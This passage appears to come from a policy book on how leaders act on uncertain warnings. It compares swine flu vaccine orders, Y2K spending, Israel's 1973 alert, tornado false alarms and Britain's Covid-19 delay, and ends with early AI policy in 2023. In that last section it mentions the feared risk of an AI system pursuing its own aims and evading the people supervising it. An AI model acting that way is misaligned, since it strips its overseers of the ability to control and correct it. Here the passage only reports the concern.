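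Ministers confirmed the decision on 17 June and asked for as much flexibility as possible. Baxter agreed to a break clause, but GSK refused one. Britain ordered 90 million doses from GSK, and in April 2010 negotiated the order down to just under 35 million.

In July the government published a "reasonable worst case" for planners, which included 65,000 deaths. The chief medical officer for England explained that this was not a prediction, but many people took it for one. The name was also misleading. As Hine explains, the scenario combined a pessimistic value for every factor, and each added pessimistic value makes a scenario less likely. For example, if three independent factors each had a 10 percent chance of being that bad, the chance of all three being that bad would be 1 in 1,000.

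The UK recorded 457 deaths from swine flu. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* puts the cost at £654 million for preparation and £587 million for the response. Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective". Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* scorned this verdict, citing the health department's figure of 12,000 deaths a year from ordinary flu.

The comparison with 12,000 is unfair, because the 12,000 is a statistical estimate and the 457 were deaths that doctors had attributed to the virus. Laboratories worldwide confirmed 18,449 deaths from the 2009 virus, while *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (2013) estimates that it killed 123,000 to 203,000 people in 2009.

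A rough calculation is a better test of Hine's verdict. Britain's transport department then valued preventing a road death at about £1.6 million, so the £587 million response had to save about 370 lives to be worth its cost. If it would have prevented a tenth of the deaths in the worst case, it would have saved 6,500 lives there, so the worst case needed about a 6 percent chance of happening to justify the response on its own. It was probably less likely than that, because it combined several worst-case assumptions. Counting milder scenarios, which were more likely, and the cost of illness and lost work makes the response easier to justify. Ministers had some of this economic evidence, but Hine found that officials had often buried it in papers on other subjects.

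### Poland's refusal

In September 2009 Poland also planned to buy vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, intended to order 4 million doses, enough for 2 million people (Isler, *Poland gearing for flu season*, 2009). She then refused to sign until the manufacturers accepted liability for side effects (PRI, *Poland's internal swine flu fight*, 2009), which they would not do. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, backed her. He said in December that the vaccine had not been tested enough and that he was acting for patients and taxpayers.

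The Hindu's *Poland refuses H1N1 vaccines* (2010) describes broad public support for Tusk, some of it based on conspiracy theories about drug companies. The civil rights ombudsman, Janusz Kochanowski, called the policy irrational and vowed to sue Kopacz. The Oxford immunologist Andrew McMichael said the mildness of the virus had saved Poland from a scandal.

| | Vaccine | Cost | Recorded deaths | Deaths per million people |
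|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | Ordered 94 million doses, bought 44 million, used about 6 million | €700–760 million | 342 | 5 |
| **Britain** | Ordered enough for everyone, with over 20 million doses left unused in England alone | £1.2 billion, including earlier preparation | 457 | 7 |
| **Poland** | Planned to buy 4 million doses, bought none | Nothing on pandemic vaccine | 182 | 5 |

On these figures Poland did as well as its neighbours without spending anything. But the Polish death total, which *The Clinical Course of Late Diagnosed Fatal Cases of A (H1N1) Influenza* gives for the period to July 2010, may be much too low. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, the Polish doctors Bochenek and Majkowski (2013) reported that deaths registered as respiratory failure rose from 434 in 2008 to 957 in 2009, and then to 1,258 in 2010, more than three times the average for 2002 to 2008. As they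 acknowledge, some of the increase may come from changes in how doctors recorded causes of death.

Even a higher toll would not show that Tusk's refusal to buy vaccine caused it, because the epidemic in Poland peaked in November and December, when most European countries were only beginning to vaccinate. The refusal also saved little money, since 4 million doses would have cost about €30 million at the French price. Tusk refused a modest order for people at high risk, which was much easier to justify than Fillon's 94 million doses. He also decided months after Fillon, when the southern hemisphere's winter had shown that the virus was usually mild.

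A later Polish government had less freedom to refuse vaccines. Poland stopped accepting Covid-19 doses that the European Commission had ordered from Pfizer on behalf of member states. In 2026 a Belgian court ordered Poland to pay Pfizer about €1.3 billion, though the ruling was open to appeal (Notes from Poland, *Belgian court orders Poland to pay Pfizer €1.3bn for Covid vaccines*, 2026).

### Eleven times as much vaccine

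The Netherlands ordered 34 million vaccine doses on 18 June 2009, enough to give every resident two. A week later Denmark ordered 3.1 million, enough for 28 percent of its people to get two doses each. The two countries have similar wealth, health systems and flu seasons, and their experts had the same information about the virus.

Baekkeskov interviewed 13 officials, experts and politicians for *Same threat, different responses* to find out why the Dutch and Danish responses differed. He found that each country's experts had followed their existing plan. The Dutch had prepared for a worst case, a highly lethal bird flu, and planned to vaccinate everybody. The Danes had prepared for the most likely pandemic, a moderate one, and planned to vaccinate the vulnerable and essential workers. In June 2009 neither group saw enough evidence to abandon its plan. The Danish experts recommended covering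 about 1.55 million people, close to the 1.6 million in their 2006 plan.

Dutch and Danish ministers both worried about blame but drew opposite conclusions. Dutch officials thought voters would forgive wasted money more readily than a vaccine shortage. The Danish health minister, Jacob Axel Nielsen, also feared criticism for doing too little, so he invited parliament's health committee to a private meeting where his experts explained the limited order. Baekkeskov concludes that the experts' existing assumptions explain the difference better than the politicians' fears do, since the experts had shaped those fears.

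His evidence has gaps, since the Dutch minister did not give an interview and those who did were recalling events four or five years old. Manufacturers also gave the earliest deliveries to the countries with the largest orders, which encouraged the Dutch to order more. But the written plans date from 2006, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. The advice a head of government receives in a crisis may be a decision that planners made years earlier about a different threat.

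### Injuries and trust

A vaccine given to millions of healthy people will harm a few of them, as happened in the American programme of 1976. By 2011 doctors had linked the 2009 vaccines to 289 cases in Sweden and Finland of narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Most of those affected were young. About 8.3 million people in the two countries had taken the vaccine, so the rate was roughly 1 in 29,000. This risk is small compared with that of a severe pandemic, but large for a healthy child facing a mild one.

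The narcolepsy cases make Tusk's caution look wiser than it was. He had no evidence of such a risk in 2009, when more than 150 million people had taken the vaccine and no unusual side effect had been found. His objection to bearing the manufacturers' liability was stronger, because a government that accepts liability for an unknown risk should count that liability as part of the cost.

The clearest sign of lost trust is in France, where seasonal flu vaccination had been rising steadily but by the end of November 2010 had fallen back to its 2006–07 level. Milon thinks the pandemic campaign deepened an existing reluctance. The timing supports this, but one season's decline cannot show whether people had stopped trusting officials, disliked the new vaccine or no longer feared flu.

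### The millennium bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read the date as 1900. Experts agreed that some programs would fail but disagreed about the consequences. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a world recession at 70 percent, while others expected a few days of inconvenience.

Bill Clinton set up a council in February 1998 under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to coordinate repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem. His administration gave agencies until the end of March 1999 to fix their most important systems, and they had finished about 92 percent by then. The federal bill, which officials had estimated at $2.3 billion in 1997, reached about $8.5 billion. The Commerce Department estimated that American business and government together spent around $100 billion, about 1 percent of a year's economic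 output. Estimates for the whole world ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, but they came largely from consultants and are much less reliable than the federal accounts.

Tony Blair gave a similar warning to British business in March 1998. He promised to train 20,000 "bug-busters" to help small firms and expanded Action 2000, an agency that publicised the problem. British central departments spent about £400 million on their own systems.

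Very little went wrong when computer dates changed to 2000. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. In the most serious known case in Britain, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield found in May 2000 that its computer had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. The laboratory had sent more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their babies' risk of Down's syndrome.

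Countries that had started late also had little trouble. Italy began its national effort only about a year before the deadline, and the State Department had worried enough about Russia and three of its neighbours to let embassy staff and their families leave. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that this showed much of the spending was wasted, and that most organisations could have repaired systems as they failed. He blamed the incentives managers faced, because one who ignored the bug risked lawsuits and disgrace, while nobody would punish one who spent too much.

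Koskinen and others replied that the late starters depended less on computers and could copy the work of those who had started earlier. Microsoft, for instance, did not need to write its corrections again for Italy. American and British spending had therefore partly protected Italy, which makes it an imperfect example of what happens without preparation.

The comparison still helps in judging how much to spend. Repairing the systems that run banks, power grids and air traffic was probably worth the money, since a failure could spread before anyone corrected it. Quiggin's case is strongest for ordinary office systems, where a wrong date was a nuisance that staff could fix in an afternoon. Clinton and Blair could not test the systems of thousands of private firms and decide which repairs could wait, and their public campaigns urged everyone to prepare.

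The Y2K bug later became a stock example of expert hype, but the evidence that this made governments slower to act on other warnings is anecdotal.

### Israel in 1973

The best-known argument that a false alarm can slow the next response concerns the war of October 1973. That spring, Israeli intelligence sources reported that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. He believed Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Concept". David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure, and persuaded Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan to let him prepare.

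The army went on alert from April to August, formed new units ahead of schedule and moved equipment closer to the fronts. Popular accounts describe a mass mobilisation of reservists, but some historians think the call-up was much more limited. The alert cost about 60 million Israeli pounds, or roughly $14 million. Zeira's assessment was right, as no attack came.

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Egyptian troops were massing at the Suez Canal, supposedly for an exercise. On 3 October military intelligence told Meir and her advisers that war was improbable. The Soviet Union then began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, but on 5 October Zeira's staff still rated an Egyptian attack unlikely. Early the next morning, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that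 a trusted Egyptian source expected war that day. Elazar asked for a general mobilisation and an air strike. Meir approved a large call-up but refused the strike, fearing that Israel would lose American support. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most reservists had reached their units. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

In April 1974, a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, blamed Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It also found that Zeira's success in May had strengthened his faith in the Concept. The commission cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, but Meir resigned within days. She wrote in her memoirs that she should have followed her instinct and mobilised.

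Historians disagree about how much the May 1973 alert mattered. The political scientist Michael Handel, writing in 1977, gave weight to the expense of repeated alerts and to the way they dull the response. According to Anwar Sadat's memoirs, Dayan explained after the war that Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at $10 million a time. But Sadat had an obvious interest in presenting the earlier alarms as his own deception.

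Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame on Zeira in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005). Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt for this situation. Zeira did not switch them on in time, and let his superiors believe that they were working and had picked up nothing. Other evidence also weakens a simple cry-wolf explanation. In late May, after the feared date had passed, Dayan told the generals to prepare for war by the end of the summer. The alert had also left the army better equipped for October than it would otherwise have been.

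The false alarm in May probably mattered most because it changed whom Meir believed. One false alarm should reduce a leader's confidence in a source only slightly. Suppose Meir thought her sources were equally likely to be good, with war following half of their warnings, or bad, with war following one in twenty. One false alarm would lower the chance of war after the next warning from 27.5 percent to about 20 percent, which would still justify a precaution as cheap as the one in May. Zeira's officers put the chance closer to zero, and nobody of equal standing in intelligence was there to dispute their estimate.

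### Repeated false alarms

Tornado warnings allow a better test, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined some 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in places with higher and lower rates of recent false alarms, allowing for the strength of the tornado, the time of day and the local population. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

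Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which is a strength, but they did not measure what people did when they received a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as having storms that are harder to forecast.

Later researchers asked people directly, with mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, though residents' impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the real one. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action. These answers may be less reliable than casualty figures, since people do not always do what they say in surveys. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had found in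 1998 that hurricane evacuations that proved unnecessary had little influence on whether South Carolina residents left the next time.

None of these studies involved heads of government, who may face only one such warning in a career and have advisers to explain why the last one proved wrong. The studies suggest that people forgive false alarms more readily than officials fear, particularly when sheltering takes only a few minutes, but Golda Meir and the French health ministry asked much more of people.

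The way experts give a warning may matter more than a few extra false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but modestly reducing them made no significant difference. When the forecast also gave the probability of frost, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

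## The costs of waiting: Covid-19 in early 2020

Overreacting to a mild virus in 2009 cost several governments money, but a government that waits for certainty about a dangerous virus can lose control of it within weeks. On 31 December 2019, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. By the end of January 2020, Chinese officials had confirmed that a new coronavirus was spreading between people and had sealed off the city, and the WHO had declared an international emergency. Leaders in London, Washington, Taipei, Wellington and Stockholm could read the same reports but acted at very different speeds.

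Experts disagreed about whether health workers could contain the virus, as they had contained SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003. People with SARS rarely infected anyone before they fell ill, so isolating the sick ended the outbreak. The outbreak killed 774 people and cost about $40 billion, according to a memoir that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence. In January 2020 nobody knew how often people without symptoms passed on the new virus.

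### Why a week matters

Covid-19 spread exponentially at first, which means that new infections multiplied by the same factor in every equal period of time. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Britain's epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

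2^(d/T)

If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies daily infections by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, and two weeks' delay by about 11. If strict measures make infections fall at the same rate whenever they begin, the size of the wave is proportional to the number of people catching the virus on the day the measures start, so starting a week late more than triples the deaths.

Leaders also see the epidemic late, because deaths lag infections. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of about 23 days for the median time from infection to death. Suppose that ten people die today, that the virus kills 1 percent of those it infects, and that infections double every four days. Those ten were among about 1,000 people who caught the virus 23 days ago. Infections have since doubled almost six times, so about 54,000 people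 are catching it today.

The case for staged commitment was different for Covid-19, because the loss grew every day that leaders waited for research. A useful first stage had to slow the virus as well as study it, for example by testing travellers and isolating their contacts.

### A plan for influenza

Britain had prepared for a pandemic, but its 2011 strategy was written for influenza. The strategy was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic virus, and it aimed to limit the damage until a vaccine arrived. The 2017 public risk register gave an estimate of up to 100 deaths from an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* criticised the focus on influenza. The Inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed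 citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*).

Nobody had planned for a lockdown, a legal order for most people to stay at home. According to UnHerd, George Osborne, the finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that no one had thought such a policy possible until China did it. The Treasury had therefore never studied what one would cost.

British ministers manage emergencies through meetings called COBR, after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, missed the first five on the coronavirus, according to a book extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired them, which is normal when one department leads. Johnson first chaired one on 2 March. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* reports that his cabinet did not meet during the February school holiday. In a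 speech on 3 February, he had worried more about overreaction, warning that panic over the virus might lead countries to restrict trade "beyond what is medically rational".

In *Module 2 Report*, the statement accompanying her second set of findings in November 2025, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". By then, she said, all four governments of the United Kingdom knew that up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus in the worst case they were planning for. Ferguson's group had published its first estimate of the death rate, about 1 percent, by 11 February. Applied to the UK population, the two figures give about 540,000 deaths.

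A cheap precaution was therefore worth taking even if the worst case was unlikely. Britain's health service normally pays up to £30,000 for a treatment that adds a year of life. At that rate, if each victim lost about ten years, the years lost in the worst case would be worth some £160 billion. If spending £1 billion on testing and tracing in February would have averted a tenth of that loss, it was justified as long as the worst case had a probability above about 6 percent. On 10 February the government's modelling group wrote that there was a "realistic probability" that the virus was already spreading in Britain or soon would be. Officials use that phrase for odds somewhat below even. The worst case was less likely than that, because it assumed that people would go on meeting as usual while others died, but a smaller epidemic would also have justified some spending.

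### One agreed view

Johnson received his scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired the group. Its minutes gave ministers a single agreed position. Officials adopted this practice after Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu response recommended "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice" (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

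Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised one of SAGE's sub-groups, told the Inquiry that the minutes left out minority views and so gave ministers too few options. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion to Johnson in person, but this did not help ministers and officials who had only the minutes. Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended the practice with an argument that applies to most heads of government. He said that a prime minister who hears conflicting opinions will ask the chief advisers which one to believe, and will end up relying on one person. Hallett found that the practice had worked on balance, but recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and that its advice include a range of options.

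Witnesses disagreed about how much delay the need for consensus caused. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, put it at two days at most. Ferguson pointed out that his group published its estimate of the death rate on 11 February, while the official modelling group did not include one in its agreed statement until after 1 March. Both may be right, since scientists can agree on a text in a day or two but may need weeks to produce several independent estimates for comparison. The epidemic would double nearly five times in the 19 days between those dates if it grew as fast as it did in mid-March.

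A worse delay arose because scientists and politicians each waited for the other to raise the question of a lockdown, much as American officials had waited for one another in the summer of 2001. John Edmunds, another of the modellers, said that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, and ministers had no detailed study of a lockdown to consider. Some advisers did question the limited ambition of the government's plan. In an exhibit that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, they recall being "quietly dismissed as not really understanding the science".

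Officials also said that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. A member of the government's behavioural advisory group said that its scientists had not supported this idea, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on such questions, made the same complaint when Johnson cited fatigue again at the Inquiry. But fatigue cannot explain the whole delay. Pagel's *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* notes that SAGE recommended a lockdown at most a week before Johnson ordered one. Whitty had a different reason for caution. Hallett found that he "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", the BBC reports.

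By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as the government had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. On 16 March Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and told households with symptoms to stay at home. The same day Ferguson's group published a forecast of about 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under milder measures. Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

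Vallance wrote in his private notes that July that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". An adviser can avoid this problem by presenting the mathematics as a choice of dates. In mid-March, an adviser could have told Johnson that if he waited until the following Monday, hospitals would face about three times as many patients.

### Twenty-three thousand deaths

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The summary of her report stated that this would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from an Imperial College model that Knock and colleagues fitted to records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests, and published in 2021. When they reran it with earlier restrictions, deaths up to July 2020 fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The margin of error on the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so earlier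 restrictions could have saved between about 10,000 and nearly 33,000 lives.

Doubling every four days would imply a larger reduction, about 70 percent. A 48 percent reduction corresponds to infections doubling about once a week, which is plausible if people had already begun to avoid each other, or if outbreaks in hospitals and care homes did not grow at the same rate as the wider epidemic.

In February 2026 the statistics regulator objected that the summary overstated certainty by saying that the model had "established" the saving (Office for Statistics Regulation, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Ferguson also confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown forward by a week. The Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).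 The model can't show how many of the 23,000 would have lived if Johnson had brought only the lockdown forward, and this limitation matters more than Connah's reply suggests. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact.

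Wood and colleagues doubt that the lockdown was needed to bring infections down. They argue that governments treat lockdown as a last resort, so they impose it after all other measures and while cases are still rising. Every wave ends eventually, so cases will fall after a lockdown whether or not it causes the fall. They estimated when infections peaked by working backwards from the date of each death, using the known distribution of times from infection to death, and found that the peak in England came before the lockdown. A separate survey of when people with antibodies first had symptoms put the peak slightly earlier.

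This method can misplace a peak by several days, because deaths from a single day's infections are spread over weeks. The survey makes it less likely that such an error explains the whole result. If Wood and colleagues are right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution had already reversed the growth in infections, and Johnson could have saved many of the same lives by bringing only those measures forward. Hallett partly agrees, and thinks a lockdown might not have been necessary if the measures of 16 March had come sooner. A witness who argued for avoiding lockdowns altogether makes the same point in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*. The two sides therefore disagree about whether compulsory measures were needed, and much less about whether Johnson acted too late.

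### What the restrictions cost

Britain's output fell by 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, according to the 2024 report as quoted by UnHerd (2024). Over the whole year it fell by 10 percent. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), the inquiry's lawyer lists other harms, including more mental illness, damage to a generation's schooling and untreated disease.

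Wood and colleagues subtract the deaths that occurred from the half a million that Ferguson's group forecast, which leaves about 300,000 lives. At ten years each, the measures saved at most 3 million years of life. They put the cost at £1 trillion, or about £330,000 for each year saved, more than ten times the health service's usual limit of £30,000 for a drug. They add that poverty shortens lives too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas and the rest widened by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life.

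The £1 trillion probably overstates the cost of the restrictions, because it adds the government's extra borrowing to the country's lost output, and much of the borrowing replaced lost income. Many people would also have stayed at home without an order. But half that cost would still be more than five times the limit, and the calculation omits children's lost schooling. The figure for lives lost through poverty is weaker, since it assumes that the financial crisis caused the widening gap. UnHerd (2025) cites several economists who found that the costs of lockdowns far exceeded the benefits, and criticises Hallett for omitting their work. In Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, a group of academics had already accused her of bias.

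These calculations are a much stronger argument against long lockdowns than against early ones. Britain produced about £42 billion a week before the pandemic, so a 25 percent fall costs about £10 billion a week. If locking down earlier had only added a week to the lockdown, the cost would have exceeded the benefit, since saving 23,000 people for ten years each is worth £7 billion at the health service's rate. But a lockdown that begins with fewer infections can be shorter. If infections halve every two weeks under lockdown, one that starts with 48 percent fewer takes about 13 fewer days to reach the same safe level. Acting a week earlier would then have saved nearly £20 billion as well as the lives.

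### What Trump heard

Donald Trump received explicit warnings in January. The journalist Bob Woodward, who interviewed him 18 times for *Rage* (2020), reports that the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told Trump on 28 January that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. O'Brien's deputy, Matthew Pottinger, had phoned doctors in China and heard that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

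The next day Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wrote in a memorandum to the National Security Council that an immediate ban on travel from China was the right choice if the chance of a pandemic was above "roughly 1%". He estimated that a year's ban would cost about $35 billion, while an uncontained pandemic might kill 543,000 Americans and cost up to $5.7 trillion. His threshold is right only if the ban would prevent nearly all of that loss. If it prevented 5 percent, the threshold would be about 12 percent. In a second memorandum, on 23 February, Navarro warned that as many as 1.2 million Americans might die and asked for at least $3 billion for protective equipment, treatments and vaccines. Trump later said that he had not seen the memoranda. Navarro's colleagues knew him as a fierce opponent of trade with China, which made it easy to discount a warning that he used to argue for a travel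 ban.

On 31 January Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from entering the United States, although the WHO had advised against such limits the day before. The ban exempted American citizens and permanent residents, and travellers kept arriving from Europe until mid-March. Genetic studies later found that most of New York's early infections had come from Europe. The government made poor use of any time the ban gained. The CDC sent out faulty test kits, and regulators did not let other laboratories freely use their own tests until 29 February.

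On 7 February Trump told Woodward, on tape, that the virus passed through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". On 26 February he told the public that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero". On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", and said he did not want to create a panic.

Avoiding panic is a legitimate aim, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said he had not seen Trump distort what the doctors told him. But Trump needed Americans to change their behaviour before they could see anyone dying, and he was telling them they did not have to. People in Republican areas cut their movements less that spring than people in Democratic areas, according to mobile phone data. Trump had limited power over lockdowns because state governors ordered them, beginning with California on 19 March.

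### Taiwan, New Zealand and Sweden

Taiwan's officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers on 31 December, the day of China's first report of the outbreak. On 20 January President Tsai Ing-wen's government opened a central command post for the epidemic, and over the next few weeks it rationed masks, barred visitors from mainland China and used travel records to find people who might have the virus. Taiwan recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020 without ordering a lockdown, and its economy grew by about 3 percent that year.

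New Zealand acted later but still early in its own epidemic. Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March, the same day Johnson announced Britain's. New Zealand then had 102 known cases and no deaths, while Britain had more than 6,600 cases and 335 deaths. Ardern's lockdown was among the strictest in the world, but by 8 June the country had no active cases, and she lifted almost every restriction except the border closure.

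Sweden closed its universities and upper secondary schools and banned large gatherings, but otherwise relied on advice. An independent commission reported in February 2022 that Sweden had been broadly right to choose voluntary measures over a lockdown. It also found that the country had done too little, too late in February and March 2020, and should have tried harder to slow the virus while learning more about it. The commission concluded that Stefan Löfven's government had depended too much on the judgement of one body, the Public Health Agency.

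Counts of Covid-19 deaths depend on how much each country tested. Excess deaths, those above the number expected from past years, are easier to compare between countries.

| | Response up to March 2020 | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| **New Zealand** | Border closed on 19 March, lockdown from 25 March | −28 |
| **Sweden** | Mostly voluntary measures from mid-March | 56 |
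| **Britain** | Voluntary measures on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 109 |
| **United States** | Travel ban in January, national advice on 16 March, state lockdowns from 19 March | 140 |

These are the WHO's estimates from May 2022, which leave out Taiwan. Taiwan's own records show about 3,000 fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019. The WHO figures cover two years, so they also reflect later waves, vaccination and each population's age and health. Sweden, which did not lock down, did better than Britain, which supports Wood and colleagues. But it did much worse than neighbouring Norway, which locked down on 12 March and had almost no excess deaths.

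### SARS, advisers or the leader

Taiwan's experience with SARS explains much of its response. The disease killed dozens of people there in 2003, and the vice president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during that outbreak. New Zealand had no such experience, and its pandemic plan, like Britain's, was written for influenza. Canada lost 44 people to SARS but still took most of its strong measures only in mid-March. In 2019 an international index of epidemic readiness ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

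New Zealand was helped by its remoteness, and its first case came only on 28 February. Geneticists traced Britain's first wave to more than 1,000 separate arrivals of the virus, mostly from Spain, France and Italy, so a ban on flights from China would have done little. But Ardern still had to decide to abandon the plan, which she did when her advisers realised in March that the virus could be controlled in a way that influenza cannot. Johnson's government was still trying to slow the spread at that point.

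Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own leaders and health powers, but they also acted late. Their advisers relied heavily on SAGE and their ministers on London, which suggests that shared advice and a shared plan contributed more to the British delay that spring than Johnson's optimism did.

The autumn is a better test of Johnson's judgement, because the dangers of the virus were well known by then. On 20 September he heard from several scientists who opposed new restrictions, including Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Alexander George would have approved of hearing dissent, but Eisenhower's departments had time to argue for ten weeks because Soviet missiles were not multiplying as fast as infections. The next day SAGE recommended a short lockdown, but Johnson chose weaker measures. Scotland used strict local restrictions and saw a slower rise in cases. Johnson ordered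 a second national lockdown in England from 5 November, more than six weeks after SAGE's advice.

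## The first decisions on advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

When experts warned heads of government about advanced AI in 2023, the worst dangers lay in systems that nobody had built yet. Leaders therefore had no rising death count to guide them, as Boris Johnson and Donald Trump had with Covid-19 by late March 2020. One sign of how fast the technology was improving was ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Within a year of its release, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Joe Biden had both acted. Trump revoked Biden's measure on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

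### A warning in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run two of the leading AI laboratories, also signed.

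They had two main dangers in mind. One was misuse, such as terrorists using an AI model to help make a weapon. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed bioweapons among the dangers. The other was loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and evades the people supervising it.

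The signatories gave no probability, date or remedy, so they told leaders even less than Einstein had told Roosevelt. The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. They thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their hope that a short text would "open up discussion". An open letter that March had proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and neither Altman nor Hassabis had signed it. Leaving out a remedy brought in more signatures, but leaders who accepted the statement still had to work out what to do.

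Other experts disagreed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' own announcement, noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought their fears absurd. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, argued that extrapolation is often no better than random, so thinking about long-term risks was unlikely to achieve much (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). If he is right, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and it is not necessarily small.

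Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports another objection, from experts who thought that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing. In the break-even formula, the harm from neglecting these problems adds to C, the cost of acting. The objection is strong against a measure that helps only to prevent extinction, and weaker against one such as testing models before release, which can also uncover ordinary faults.

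### Sunak and the laboratory heads

Sunak heard the warning directly from the people building the technology. On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement was published, he met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The three lab heads agreed to work with a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding.

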